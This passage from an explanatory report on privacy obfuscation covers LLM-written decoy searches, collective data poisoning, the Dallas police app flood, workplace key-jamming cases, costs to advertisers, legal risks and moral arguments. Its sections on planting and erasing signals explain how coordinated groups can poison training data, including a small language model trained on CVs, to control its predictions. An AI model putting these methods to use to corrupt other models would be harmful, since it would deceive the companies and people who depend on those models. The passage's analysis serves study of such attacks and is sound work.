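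A score of 40 among only 250 people is still a serious risk, and 16 posts is a short history. The method also suits someone about to release a collection of texts better than someone who posts every day, because a daily poster's earlier posts are already public and only new ones can be reworded before anyone sees them. Because the method preserves meaning, it leaves in place much of what Lermen and colleagues' system uses.

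### Language models as writers and judges of decoys

A language model can write a plausible search, comment or browsing plan on any subject for almost nothing, whereas the older fake-query tools relied on headlines and dictionaries.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) reports a test of such decoys. A research agent on the user's own computer visits dozens of websites to answer her question, and someone watching the network sees only the sites' names. GPT-4o tried to reconstruct the question from those names. To confuse GPT-4o, another model wrote decoy questions on related subjects with a different purpose, and the agent researched them at the same time as the real one. For example, a question about helping a friend with depression might be paired with a decoy about whether yoga or meditation is better for sleep.

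Another model scored each reconstruction for how well it matched the real question. The average score fell from 0.415 to 0.19 with one decoy and to 0.175 with five, so the first decoy accounted for most of the drop. Mixing all the visited sites in random order weakened the defence, though the researchers had expected it to help. The average was then 0.285 with one decoy and 0.22 with five.

Hiding the user's traits over a week of browsing was harder. The model wrote decoys for an invented person who differed from the user in, for example, religion or politics. Median accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.68 for guesses about work, but only from 0.44 to 0.41 for demographic traits, and it didn't change for habits. The researchers re-ran their original attack for this test, so the results don't show how accurately a profiler who expected decoys would have guessed.

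The timing of a decoy matters as well as its wording. Al Ameen tried to hide when people wake and go to sleep by adding fake searches at chosen hours, an average of 14 per person. A simple program picked the hours, without a language model. One profiler guessed from the most common hour of each day's first and last activity. The decoys cut its correct answers from 21 to 11 out of 32, while the same number of searches at random times cut them only to 20. But a second profiler, which used the median hour, improved from 16 to 18 because the decoys happened to pull some medians towards the truth. Al Ameen suggests that a language model could write the searches while the planning program decides what they should achieve. The experiment did not test whether a profiler could tell these decoys from real searches. A profiler that could identify them all would recover its original answers.

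Language models should be good at picking out decoy searches. SimAttack compared only words, so it would classify a user's first search for a maternity clinic as a decoy, but a language model could connect it with last month's search for baby names. Lermen and colleagues already use models for similar judgements, first to discard comments that reveal nothing about the writer and then to decide which of 15 candidates fits an account. In a more direct example of filtering, GPT-4o removed the odd strings in Yan and colleagues' test, but those strings were much easier to spot than a well-written decoy search.

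The decoy writer can also have a model check each decoy against the user's history before sending it. But as described earlier for single searches, decoys that fit her habits perfectly also confirm them. The profiler can keep the text until a better model is available, as with stored searches and photographs.

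## Noise added by many people together

Someone who sends decoys or rewrites her posts changes her own profile but hardly anyone else's, because her data is a tiny fraction of what the profiler's model learned from millions of people. If enough people falsify their data in the same way, however, the model can learn a false pattern and apply it to everybody, including people who know nothing about the effort.

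To teach a model a specific error, many people have to add the same false data. If a thousand people all attach the same odd phrase to the same false label, the model can learn to associate the two. A thousand TrackMeNot users who each send different decoys make the training data noisier without pushing the model in any particular direction.

### Planting a signal

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory of how large such a group has to be. In the theory, a company trains a classifier on records from a population. Each record has features x, which the company observes, and a label y, which it wants to predict. A share α (alpha) of the population forms a group, and its members alter their records by an agreed rule before the company collects them.

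Suppose a music service trains a model to guess people's ages from what they play, using the ages that some users gave when they signed up. The members of a group all play the same obscure track and say they are over 65. If the model learns the connection, anyone can play the track to be classified as over 65, which lets people hide their real age even if the company offers no opt-out.

Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal. They write g(x) for a record with the group's mark added, y* for the label the group wants and f for the company's finished model. The group's success is

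S(α) = probability that f(g(x)) = y*, for a random member of the population

and their Theorem 3.3 gives a lower bound on it:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × Δ × ξ − ε ÷ (1 − ε)

Here ξ (xi) is the largest share of ordinary records that already look like marked ones. Δ (delta) measures how strongly those records point to a label other than y*. It is the largest gap among them between the probability of the most likely label and that of y*, so it can't exceed 1. ε measures how far the model falls short of the best possible classifier, and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. With an ε of 0.05, the model's predictions are those that would be best if somebody had changed up to 5 per cent of its training data.

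Suppose the service has a million users, of whom 1,000 join the group (α = 0.001), and one in 10,000 of the others plays the track anyway (ξ = 0.0001). With Δ at its worst-case value of 1 and a perfectly trained model (ε = 0), the bound is 1 − 999 × 0.0001, or about 90 per cent.

The group can be this small because few people outside it play the track. About 1,000 records combine the track with the false age, and only about 100 combine it with a different age. If those 100 people had similar tastes in other music, they might outnumber the members among, say, jazz fans who play the track. But they can outnumber the members only in parts of the data that hold about a tenth of the group, so the mark works for the other nine tenths.

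The required share rises quickly as the mark becomes more common. For 90 per cent success, again with Δ = 1 and ε = 0, the bound gives these figures:

| Ordinary records that already have the mark | Share of people that is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |

A badly trained model weakens the guarantee. At an ε of 0.05, the share in the top row doubles to 0.2 per cent, and above about 0.09, the bound can't guarantee 90 per cent success however large the group is.

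People often control their features but not their label. A job applicant writes her own CV, but a recruiter may decide which skills to file it under. In that case only members who already have the target label can usefully add the mark. The bound then depends on p, the lowest probability of the target label for any record:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p) ÷ (p × α)) × ξ − ε ÷ (1 − ε)

If p is 0.1, the group needs 0.9 per cent of the population instead of 0.1.

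### Erasing a signal

A planted signal lets people mislead the model when they choose to. Someone who objects to profiling may prefer that the model stop using a certain fact about her at all. Hardt and colleagues call this erasing a signal. The group succeeds if the model gives the same answer with or without the fact:

S(α) = probability that f(x) = f(g(x))

where g(x) is now the record with that fact removed. Members leave their features alone and change their label to the most common one among people whose records look the same without the fact. The bound is

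S(α) ≥ 1 − (2 × (1 − α) ÷ α) × τ − ε ÷ (1 − ε)

and τ (tau) measures how much the fact reveals. For each record, it takes the label whose probability changes most when the company sees the fact, and then averages those changes over the population.

Suppose half of the music service's users listen after midnight, and 60 per cent of them are under 30, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The group wants to stop the model from inferring age from listening hours. Overall, 40 per cent of users are under 30. Knowing whether a user listens after midnight raises or lowers the chance that they are under 30 by 20 points, so τ is 0.2. The bound then guarantees 90 per cent success only if at least 80 per cent of users take part.

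The bound is very conservative here. The model will stop predicting that night listeners are under 30 once fewer than half of them report being under 30. Every member of the group reports an older age, so this happens when the group includes slightly more than one user in six. That is still about 167,000 people out of a million, compared with 1,000 for the planted track.

Erasing is harder because the group has to outweigh a true pattern that runs through everybody's data. It is hardest for the facts people most want to hide from a profiler, since those tend to reveal the most. Members also need to know which label is most common among people like them, which individuals can rarely find out. Hardt and colleagues suggest that members pool their data to estimate it, but people who dislike profiling may not want to give their records to an organiser either. Even if the model stops using listening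 hours, it can still predict a user's age from the songs.

### The CV experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested only planting in their experiments. They used 29,783 CVs from a freelancing platform and trained a small language model to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. The mark was a small dash, a rare formatting symbol, placed after every twentieth word. They measured success by adding the dashes to every CV in the test set and counting how often the model predicted the target skill.

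When the group could change both the text and the label, it controlled the model's predictions by changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training CVs (0.5 per cent). When it could change only the text, it had to mark about 10 per cent of the CVs that already had the target skill. This was 1 to 5 per cent of all CVs, depending on the skill. The model then listed the target skill among its predictions, but did not reliably put it first.

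Longer training made the model easier to control, as the theory predicts. Random errors in other people's labels also made it easier to control, because they weakened the patterns that competed with the mark. In principle, people who enter random false details about themselves could help an organised group without knowing it.

These results apply to a company that trains on whatever data it receives. Hardt and colleagues did not test what happens when the company checks for odd dashes. The theory also treats the group as a random sample of the population, which people who organise against profiling probably are not.

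### Rival groups

Several groups may try to influence the same model at once. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, again with CVs. Two groups each planted a mark for a different purpose. Each succeeded almost every time when it acted alone, but in some combinations success fell to nearly 25 per cent when both acted. The groups were not trying to obstruct each other, and real groups might not know about each other.

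Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to any number of groups in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. Leaving out sampling error, a group wins on a particular kind of marked record if

its own weight − opposition from other groups − opposition from everyone else − ε ÷ (1 − ε) > 0

A group's weight is its share of the population multiplied by the share of its members' records that contain the false data. If 1 per cent of the music service's users attach the track to "over 65" and another 2 per cent attach it to "under 20", only the larger group succeeds. If both groups attach it to "over 65", their weights add up.

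This formula leaves out interference between groups with different marks. Karan and colleagues point out that campaigns with seemingly separate goals can still interfere with each other, because they all change the weights of the same model.

Battiloro and colleagues also show that a small group can know little in advance about whether it will succeed. Its members see only their own records and have to estimate the rest, so the bound subtracts allowances for sampling error. Each allowance is √(ln(1/γ) ÷ 2k), where k is the number of records and γ (gamma) is the accepted chance of a larger error. With 1,000 members and a γ of one in a thousand, the allowances come to about 0.12, while the group's total weight in a population of a million is only 0.001, so the bound guarantees no success. Hardt and colleagues succeeded with fewer than 125 CVs, so the group might well succeed anyway, but it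 couldn't prove this to anyone it asked to join. That matters because people who alter their data may be taking a risk, as *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) notes.

### How the company trains its model

A group's success also depends on the learning algorithm. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* examines this because real classifiers seldom behave like the ideal ones in the theory. The clearest evidence is about training that protects privacy.

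In ordinary training, each record changes the model slightly so that it fits that record better. In differentially private training, the company limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to the combined change from each batch. This guarantees that the finished model reveals little about any single record. It also makes a rare mark harder to learn, because only a few records move the model towards it.

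Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Crowding Out the Noise*, using CVs, handwritten digits, photographs of objects and bank marketing records. In all four datasets, groups needed more members for near-perfect success when the privacy guarantee was stronger. Protecting individuals from the company in this way therefore makes it harder for them to influence it as a group.

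Solanki and colleagues found no evidence that any company uses private training to block such groups, though they warn that one could. In their tests on CVs and photographs, private training could not rule out significant influence from a group without making the company's model uncompetitive.

### Poisoning, striking or switching

False data is one way for users to put pressure on a company that depends on their data. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of power "data leverage" and compares poisoning with withholding data and giving it to a competitor.

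| Method | What people do | How many it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Stop supplying data, or delete it | A large share of users |
| Poisoning | Supply false data | Under 1 to 3% of the training data if experts craft it; a majority of users if they simply lie |
| Conscious data contribution | Give data to a competitor | About 20% of users can bring it to about 80% of its best possible performance |

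These figures are rough guides. The low ones for poisoning come from laboratory attacks on classifiers, and the majority figure is a guess at what would make a dataset unusable.

Strikes need so many people because extra data is worth less the more a company already has. A company with billions of users can lose a million of them with little effect on its models. The same million could make a great difference to a small competitor, so switching to one can work with fewer people. However, the competitor also needs money and customers, and it may build profiles of its own.

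Vincent and colleagues point out that poisoning becomes a strike if the company detects and deletes the false data. They suggest that people could do this on purpose by running AdNauseam so that the search engine has to discard their click records.

This is a poor result for a group that wants to harm the company's models, because a small strike achieves little. But it may be ideal for someone who only wants to avoid being profiled, as long as the company discards her real data along with the decoys instead of removing only the decoys.

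### Flooding a police app

Crowds can also try to make a monitoring channel unusable by filling it with false entries. This is much simpler than planting a signal, since no model has to learn anything and the entries don't have to look real.

The best-known case began on 31 May 2020, when the Dallas police asked on Twitter for video of illegal activity at the protests over the killing of George Floyd. People could upload it to iWatch Dallas, an app for anonymous tips. The Star-Telegram reported that fans of Korean pop music replied with memes, photographs and "fancams", short clips of their favourite performers. Others called on people to send the clips through the app itself. NYLON quoted one post that read "Flood it with fancams". According to the Daily Dot, people also submitted memes, film clips and videos of police violence.

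Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, found that one call to send fancams appeared at 6.38 that evening, and that by 7.26 the police had announced that the app was "down temporarily" because of "technical difficulties". It was still down when HuffPost tested it in the middle of the next afternoon.

It is uncertain whether the clips caused this. The Daily Dot stated as fact that the fans had shut the app down. But according to NYLON, the police confirmed only an interruption in service, not its cause. Neither the police nor the app's maker answered questions from the Dallas Observer. Truth or Fiction concluded that the flood of clips was a possible cause.

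The timing makes a connection likely, but only the police could see what arrived through the app. Many of the clips that reporters described were replies on Twitter, which would not have affected the app. The posts also drew the attention of people who had never heard of it, and this publicity could have overloaded it without any false videos. Or the police might have switched it off to avoid sorting through the clips.

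Even if the clips were responsible, flooding a channel works only for a short time. Fancams show pop stars dancing and look nothing like footage of a street protest, so the police could have filtered out most of them with simple software. Flooding is therefore most useful when a channel matters for only a few days. The police can also still use other sources, such as street cameras and the protesters' own posts.

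### Holding a group together

The fans in Dallas needed one public instruction and one evening, but a group that wants to change a model has to get many people to falsify their data in the same way, perhaps for months. Some of them will prefer to let others do the work.

Hardt and colleagues describe this problem with a simple model from economics. Taking part has a cost c, measured on the same scale as success. People who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit (a different γ from the one in the sampling formula). Joining is worthwhile for a self-interested person only if

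S(α) > c ÷ (1 − γ)

If the cost is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once the group succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. By the earlier bound, 125 users out of a million can achieve that with a mark as rare as the obscure track. The group can then grow by itself, so an organiser might only have to pay or persuade the first members. But if outsiders get 95 per cent of the benefit, the success rate would have to exceed 200 per cent, which is impossible, so a self-interested person would never join.

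A planted signal can benefit outsiders, depending on whether the members keep the track secret. If they publish it, anyone can play it without having lied about their age. Erasing has the worst free-rider problem, because a profiling model that stops using listening hours stops using them for everyone. It therefore needs the most people and gives each of them the least reason to join. Some will still take part out of conviction, which the theoretical model leaves out.

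In tests with film ratings, Karan and colleagues found that a group's effectiveness depended more on its size than on how similar its members were.

Members also leave. If the music service retrains its model only on recent data, the group has to replace them. The guaranteed success rate falls from 90 per cent with 1,000 members to 80 per cent with 500, 50 per cent with 200 and zero with 100. If the service keeps old records, the departed members' data still helps until the group has to change its mark. Former members can't then update their records, and current members who miss the announcement keep using the old mark.

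The group might have to change its mark often, because a profiler can easily find a pattern that many people share. In theory, rare marks work better, but an analyst would look for a rare mark that always comes with the same label. In the CV experiment, a company could have defeated the group by deleting the dashes. A more common mark is less suspicious but needs far more people, up to 9 per cent of users if 1 per cent already have it. It is also hard for a large group to keep its mark secret, because recruiting in public tells the company what to remove.

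The members could split into smaller groups with different marks, but each group would then need enough people of its own. Until the company deletes a mark, it can also use the mark to identify the members. Someone who joined to keep her age private may have revealed to the company that she belongs to a group trying to deceive it.

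## What noise costs and who pays

### The user's computer

Noise first burdens the person who adds it, because the software runs on her own computer. Fake page visits add only a small load. Zhang and colleagues measured Harpo's load in 300 browsing sessions of 20 pages each, on an ordinary laptop with 8 GB of memory and a home wifi connection.

| Noise share | Extra processor use | Extra memory use | Extra loading time per page |
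|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 0.20 seconds |
| 20% | 8.8% | 4.0% | 0.26 seconds |

Few people would notice a delay of a fifth of a second, but doubling the noise share has mixed benefits. It raised the share of false segments in Oracle's profiles by a third and the number of changed segments by only 3 per cent.

Fake video views are a heavier burden. In one De-Harpo test, 70 per cent of the videos played were noise. At that rate, someone who watches 30 videos a day has to let the software play another 70, which would soon use up a phone plan with a data limit. The user also gets worse recommendations, except where the software can repair them.

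### False labels and suspicion

A false label does little harm if it only leads to advertisements for sofas, but it could do more if it reached a lender, an insurer or the police. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Harpo could leave chosen segments unchanged, partly because a user may not want a sensitive false segment in her profile.

There seems to be no documented case of a lender or insurer rejecting someone because of a decoy. Credit reports consist mostly of loans and payments, which fake searches don't affect, so the danger would come from companies that score people on less conventional data. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit files, and the GDPR gives Europeans a right to have false personal data corrected. But people can exercise these rights only if they find out that a decoy has counted against them.

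There is better evidence that real searches can attract the police. In 2013, detectives in Suffolk County, New York, visited a family because the husband's former employer had reported searches for "pressure cooker bombs" and "backpacks" on his work computer. A tool that copies phrases from news feeds could send similar searches in the week after a bombing, and an employer reading the log might not realise that software had made them.

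Privacy tools can also draw attention to the people who use them. In 2014, the German broadcasters NDR and WDR published rules from XKeyscore, a search system used by the US National Security Agency. The rules singled out people who had looked up Tor or Tails, an operating system that sends all its traffic through Tor. Neither tool adds noise, but an agency could easily write a similar rule for a browser extension that does.

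### Pretending to be at the keyboard

The best-documented penalties for adding false data have fallen on employees who faked activity on their work computers. Employers often use keyboard and mouse activity to judge whether people at home are working. After a few minutes without input, a chat program shows the employee as away, monitoring software starts counting idle time, and eventually the computer goes to sleep.

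The crudest way to prevent this is to put something heavy on a key, which British police forces call key jamming. Their staff have used picture frames, staplers and drinks cans, according to GB News' *Police officers dismissed for pretending to work by weighing down laptop keys*. Mouse jigglers serve the same purpose. Some physically move the mouse, some plug into the computer and imitate one, and others are programs that generate the movements. Banking Dive reported that they cost between $4 and $40 on Amazon.

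These methods work against software that only checks whether there has been any input, but they are easy to detect if the software also records what the input was. A held key might repeat 30 times a second, or 108,000 times an hour, while a fast typist makes about 24,000 presses an hour on many different keys. A jiggler leaves a less obvious pattern, but a pointer that moves for hours without a click or a typed word is still suspicious. Some employers also use programs that take screenshots, which *Wells Fargo fires over a dozen employees for faking mouse movements* (Tom's Guide) mentions as a way to check.

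In May 2024, the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people from its wealth and investment management unit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024), the bank gave the reason as "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work" in filings with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. At least one of those dismissed had worked there for more than seven years. The bank didn't explain in the filings how it found out, and it is unclear from the published wording whether anyone had left work undone. Other firms can read such filings when they hire, so the dismissals may have made it harder for these people to find new jobs.

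Most of the later cases come from British police forces, which publish the results of misconduct hearings. The clearest figures are from Durham. According to HR Grapevine's *'Tactics to deceive'* (2025), a hearing found that a detective had jammed a key 38 times on 12 days in December 2024 and January 2025. He had spent 45 of his 85 logged-in hours pretending to work, a noise share of 53 per cent. The hearing ruled that he would have been dismissed if he had not already resigned.

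In September 2025, Greater Manchester Police began misconduct investigations into 26 officers, staff and contractors after its anti-corruption unit looked for "abnormal keystroke behaviour" on the force's devices. *Police sacks 50 keyboard jammers who faked working from home*, an article by the employment law firm didlaw, puts the number at 28 and says the investigation began with a tip-off, after which keystroke software identified the people involved. The fake keystrokes may therefore have passed as real work until someone reported them.

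At least four of the Manchester cases had led to hearings by the end of the year. Greater Manchester Police's *GMP Misconduct Outcome’s Oct – Dec 2025* lists one dismissal for key jamming and three people who would have been dismissed if they had still worked there. GB News counted 14 British forces that had dismissed people or made them resign over the practice. In June 2026, a panel reached a similar decision about a former Wiltshire constable who had worked on a domestic abuse team (Webb, 2026, *Wiltshire police officer on domestic abuse team ‘pretended to work’*).

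In one large case, Devon and Cornwall Police accused eleven experienced detectives of gross misconduct for using a macro (a short automated series of commands) or "key agitator" to keep their computers awake while they worked from home. *Craig Rush secures dismissal of Gross Misconduct allegations* (Baker, 2026) reports that all the allegations failed at the close of the force's case, after two and a half weeks of legal argument. This account comes from the chambers of a barrister who acted for two of the detectives and doesn't give the reasons for the decision. *Mark Aldred and Susannah Stevens secure dismissal of gross misconduct allegations*, from QEB Hollis Whiteman, the chambers that represented four others, also describes a macro that kept a computer awake.

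Keeping a computer awake is weak evidence that its user wasn't working. A detective who spends an hour on the phone or reading a paper file may not touch the keyboard, and might use a macro only to avoid logging in again. The Durham case was stronger because the investigators could quantify the hours of pretence.

Nobody knows how many people use these devices without being caught, so the cases don't show how often employers detect them. But deceiving an employer is riskier than deceiving most profilers, because an employer controls the computer, can examine one person's records closely and can dismiss her. An advertising company that spots a decoy will probably ignore it.

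Some ways of looking busy also waste other people's time. *Mouse jiggling, email scheduling and unnecessary meetings* (Cawley, 2026) includes needless meetings among the tricks that remote workers allegedly use. Unlike a mouse jiggler, an hour-long meeting with five colleagues takes up five hours of their time.

### Advertisers and publishers

Fake clicks can cost advertisers money. Suppose a small shop pays $1 per click and spends $20 a day. If AdNauseam makes five of the day's 20 clicks and the advertising network doesn't notice, the shop gets 15 real visitors, at $1.33 each. Google doesn't charge for invalid clicks that it detects before billing, so the loss depends on how many it misses. The network and the website that showed the advertisement normally share the money from undetected clicks. Someone who uses AdNauseam to protest against Google may therefore be sending the company some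 of the shop's money, at least until advertisers cut their spending.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Harpo avoids "overt ad fraud" because it doesn't click on advertisements. But it can still make advertisers overpay. In the main live test, it raised bids by an average of $1.53 per 1,000 views. If advertisers paid what they bid, a Harpo user who saw 100 advertisements a day would cost them about $56 more a year. Much of this would go to publishers, the websites that show the advertisements. Their gain would last only until advertisers noticed that these users weren't buying anything and bid less.

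The shops whose pages Harpo visits could lose money too. Many online shops pay to advertise to people who have looked at their products, so a fake visit could lead a shop to spend money on someone who has never seen its website. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this cost.

Zhang and colleagues argue that noise does less damage to the advertising industry than blocking does. If noise made profiling useless, advertisers could still use contextual advertising, which matches advertisements to the page instead of the person, for example by placing an advertisement for boots beside an article about hiking. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that contextual advertising is about 52 per cent less valuable than profiled advertising. At that rate, a publisher that earned $10 from profiled advertisements would earn $4.80 from contextual ones, and nothing from visitors who blocked all advertisements.

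This comparison is reasonable for publishers but much less so for advertisers. An advertiser usually pays nothing when someone blocks its advertisement, but noise can make the advertiser pay to reach the wrong person. The argument also assumes that Harpo's users would otherwise block advertisements. If they would have done nothing, noise only adds to the industry's losses.

Estimates of what profiling is worth also vary widely. In 2019, Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti estimated from one large media company's sales that a tracking cookie raised a publisher's revenue by about 4 per cent. In 2020, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du estimated that advertisements shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting brought in 52 per cent less than those shown to people who had not. In 2024, Google reported that removing third-party cookies cut revenue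 for publishers on its Ad Manager system by 34 per cent, or by 20 per cent if they used its proposed replacement.

All three estimates are about missing data, which advertisers can allow for by bidding less. False data could cost them more per user, because they bid as if it were true. There seems to be no reliable estimate of the total loss, but it is probably small compared with losses from organised advertising fraud, because so few people use noise tools.

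### Researchers, road users and mistaken identity

Noise can also affect people who have nothing to do with the profiling. False answers have damaged research, although the best-known example comes from teenagers who were apparently joking. In the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, a large US study that began in the 1990s, some pupils wrote on a school questionnaire that they had an artificial limb. When interviewers later visited these pupils at home, almost none had one. Such answers can badly distort findings about small groups, because a few jokers may outnumber the real members.

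The same could happen with search data, which researchers use to track illness and public opinion. If 10,000 people ran TrackMeNot day and night, and each copy sent ten decoy searches an hour, they would send about 2.4 million decoys a day. Google reported in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day, so fewer than one search in 5,000 would be fake. This would hardly affect common searches. But if one decoy in a thousand named a rare disease from the news, researchers would see 2,400 extra searches for it a day. That might look like an outbreak, although nobody has documented privacy tools causing such an error.

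Simon Weckert, the artist who designed the camouflage shirt, has shown that false data can alter a public map. In a video released in 2020, he pulled a small cart containing 99 phones through Berlin. Google Maps counted the slow-moving phones as cars and displayed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. Drivers who relied on the map may have taken a longer route, but nobody measured whether any did.

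The evidence of harm is also incomplete for the fancams sent to the Dallas police. People with genuine tips couldn't use the app while it was down, but the clips may not have caused the failure, and the reports include no example of a lost tip. If the clips got through, someone had to delete them or write a filter. Moderators on other services would face similar work if users posted large numbers of decoys, but there seem to be no figures for how much of their time privacy noise has taken.

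Mistaken identity could do the most harm to an individual. Fawkes is supposed to make a system match its user to somebody else or to nobody. If a police camera then matches the user to another person in its database, that person may have to explain where they were. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's second number-plate border carries a similar risk, because the false number it produces could belong to another driver.

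Recognition errors have already harmed people without any deliberate noise. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to security footage. No known wrongful arrest has resulted from a cloak or a patterned garment, but a tool that works by causing false matches could lead to one. A pattern that stops a detector from finding a person at all doesn't create this risk for strangers.

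### When the profiler collects more

Profilers who no longer trust their data may collect more of it, and the workplace cases provide some evidence of this. Greater Manchester Police responded to key jamming by examining keystrokes for unusual patterns, stopping the people under investigation from working from home and promising to scrutinise their managers more closely. Software that looks for a jammed key has to check the typing of every employee, including those who have never faked anything.

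Cameras are an obvious next step, because a jiggler can't imitate a face. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) reports on a New Jersey lawsuit against Sutherland Healthcare Solutions. A remote employee alleges that the company dismissed her after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day, or every three minutes of an eight-hour shift. The case is an example of how far monitoring can go, but it isn't evidence that noise caused the monitoring, because the report doesn't link the software to faked activity.

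In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website ask for proof that a visitor's browser and device were genuine. One reason they gave was that advertisers want to pay for views by people, not bots. After critics objected that it could shut out unusual browsers and extensions, Google dropped the proposal later that year.

Fraudsters run far more fake traffic than privacy tools do, and websites would want to keep them out even if AdNauseam and TrackMeNot didn't exist, so those tools aren't to blame for this proposal. But the same checks can detect both fraudsters and privacy tools, and they apply to every visitor. Noise could therefore reduce privacy for people who don't use it, especially if it became popular enough for profilers to treat it as a problem in its own right. So far, the evidence for this is much stronger in workplaces than on the web.

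### Legal exposure

There seems to be no reported court ruling in the United States or the European Union against someone who used a noise tool to protect their own privacy. The closest cases involve researchers, businesses, protesters and fraudsters, so they give only a rough idea of the risk.

The most likely problem is a breach of contract, because many services' terms forbid automated use or false information. A company can usually respond by closing the account. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers asked a US court whether it would be a crime to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination. The court held that merely breaking a website's terms would not violate the access rules in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer misuse. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read these rules narrowly, holding that a police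 officer had not violated them when he took money to search a number-plate database, because his job entitled him to use it.

Companies can still sue for breach of contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a court found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's terms, partly because its contractors had used fake profiles. A company would have much less reason to sue an ordinary user with a few decoys.

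EU consumer law lets courts strike out unfair terms. In 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook had to let two people who had joined before the GDPR took effect use false names on their accounts. But it accepted that Facebook could require their real names when they signed up. The ruling therefore helps people hide their names from other users but does little to help them hide their names from Facebook.

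A large volume of noise could raise a different issue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also prohibits intentional damage to a computer, including any impairment of the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a trade union bombarded a building company with calls and emails that clogged its voicemail and disrupted its email. An appeals court ruled that this could count as damage and let the claim continue. One person's decoy searches would hardly disrupt Google in this way. A group that poisoned a company's training data might be accused of impairing the data's "integrity", but no court seems to have decided whether adding a false record does that.

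In the EU, a 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise serious interference with computer systems, including by entering data, at least when the case isn't minor. It also covers damaging or altering existing data without permission, but that provision may not apply to someone who only adds false records. In 2006, a higher court in Frankfurt acquitted an organiser of a 2001 protest against deportation flights, in which protesters had used software to overload Lufthansa's website. The court found that the protest was neither coercion nor unlawful alteration of data. Germany broadened its law on computer sabotage the following year, so a protester could not safely rely on that decision now.

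Prosecutors have won cases against people who committed click fraud for money. In 2021, a New York jury convicted Aleksandr Zhukov of wire fraud for using rented servers to fake advertisement views, which brought in more than $7 million. AdNauseam's users are in a very different position because they don't receive money from their clicks. A website owner who used the extension to click on advertisements on their own site would be much closer to Zhukov's position. An advertiser could also try to sue an ordinary user for the cost of fake clicks, but this appears to be untested.

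False reports to the police carry a clearer risk. Texas makes it a crime to deceive the police with a false statement that matters to a criminal investigation, and German law punishes people who invent a crime or knowingly accuse an innocent person. In 2019, a US judge sentenced Tyler Barriss to 20 years in prison for hoax calls, including one that led police to shoot a man dead at his home in Kansas. The fancams sent to the Dallas police were very different, because a clip of a pop star dancing is not false evidence of a crime, as a doctored video of a real person breaking a window would be.

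## The moral arguments for and against

Someone who adds noise deceives a profiler on purpose, and other people sometimes pay for it, so she needs a justification. Brunton and Nissenbaum offer the most developed one. It has three premises:

1. Profilers hold power over people who did not freely accept it and cannot escape it at a reasonable price.
2. These people have no stronger remedy within reach.
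3. Noise reduces the profiler's power, and the harm it does is in proportion to what it protects.

If all three are true, it is morally permissible for people to add false data. The third depends partly on how well the tools work, so the moral case also depends on the test results.

### Power that nobody agreed to

Besides the heavy burden of opting out, Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that data collection shifts risk from companies to the people they profile. A lender that collects detailed credit records loses less money to bad borrowers, but the borrower now runs the risk that a subcontractor will leak her records, the lender will sell them, or another company will acquire them in a bankruptcy. She might think this trade is fair, but she was not asked to negotiate it.

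They also draw on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as security against arbitrary interference, meaning interference by someone who doesn't have to consider the interests and ideas of whoever suffers it. On a more familiar definition, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Pettit's standard counterexample is a slave with a kind master, who isn't free because the master could give a harsh order at any time, even if he never does. Similarly, an insurer that could raise a woman's premium because of her searches has power over her even if it never does so. Nissenbaum made a similar argument in a talk at MIT, which the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman summarised on his blog. She called the problem "data tyranny", drawing on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that people are tyrannised to the extent that others can control them by arbitrary decisions.

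Pettit's definition explains how profiling can be wrong before it has hurt anyone, but it gives less support to adding false data as the remedy. Pettit wants the powerful to lose their capacity to interfere. Decoy searches make the insurer less well informed but leave it free to set any premium it likes. A premium based on a decoy search is, if anything, more arbitrary than one based on a real search. A law against using search records to set premiums would fit the definition much better.

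Brunton and Nissenbaum doubt that such remedies will come soon. They don't expect companies to restrain themselves, because a company that collects less data risks losing money to rivals that collect more. They consider the law too slow, and point out that businesses and parts of government lobby against it. Zuckerman is also pessimistic about regulation, but has more hope for public pressure and for companies that compete on privacy.

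They hold search engines and users to the same standard of proportion. A search engine has good reason to log queries to improve its results, but in their view it goes too far if it keeps them indefinitely and combines them with other online activity to profile people more closely. A user may send enough decoys to foil profiling, but not so many that the search engine stops working. She should also ask whether a less harmful method would work as well. When Howe and Nissenbaum applied these tests to AdNauseam, they judged its aims defensible but did not settle whether an alternative would do less harm, because they found the harms too uncertain to compare. That leaves a large gap in the argument, since a tool that protects nobody can't be proportionate unless it has some other value, such as protest.

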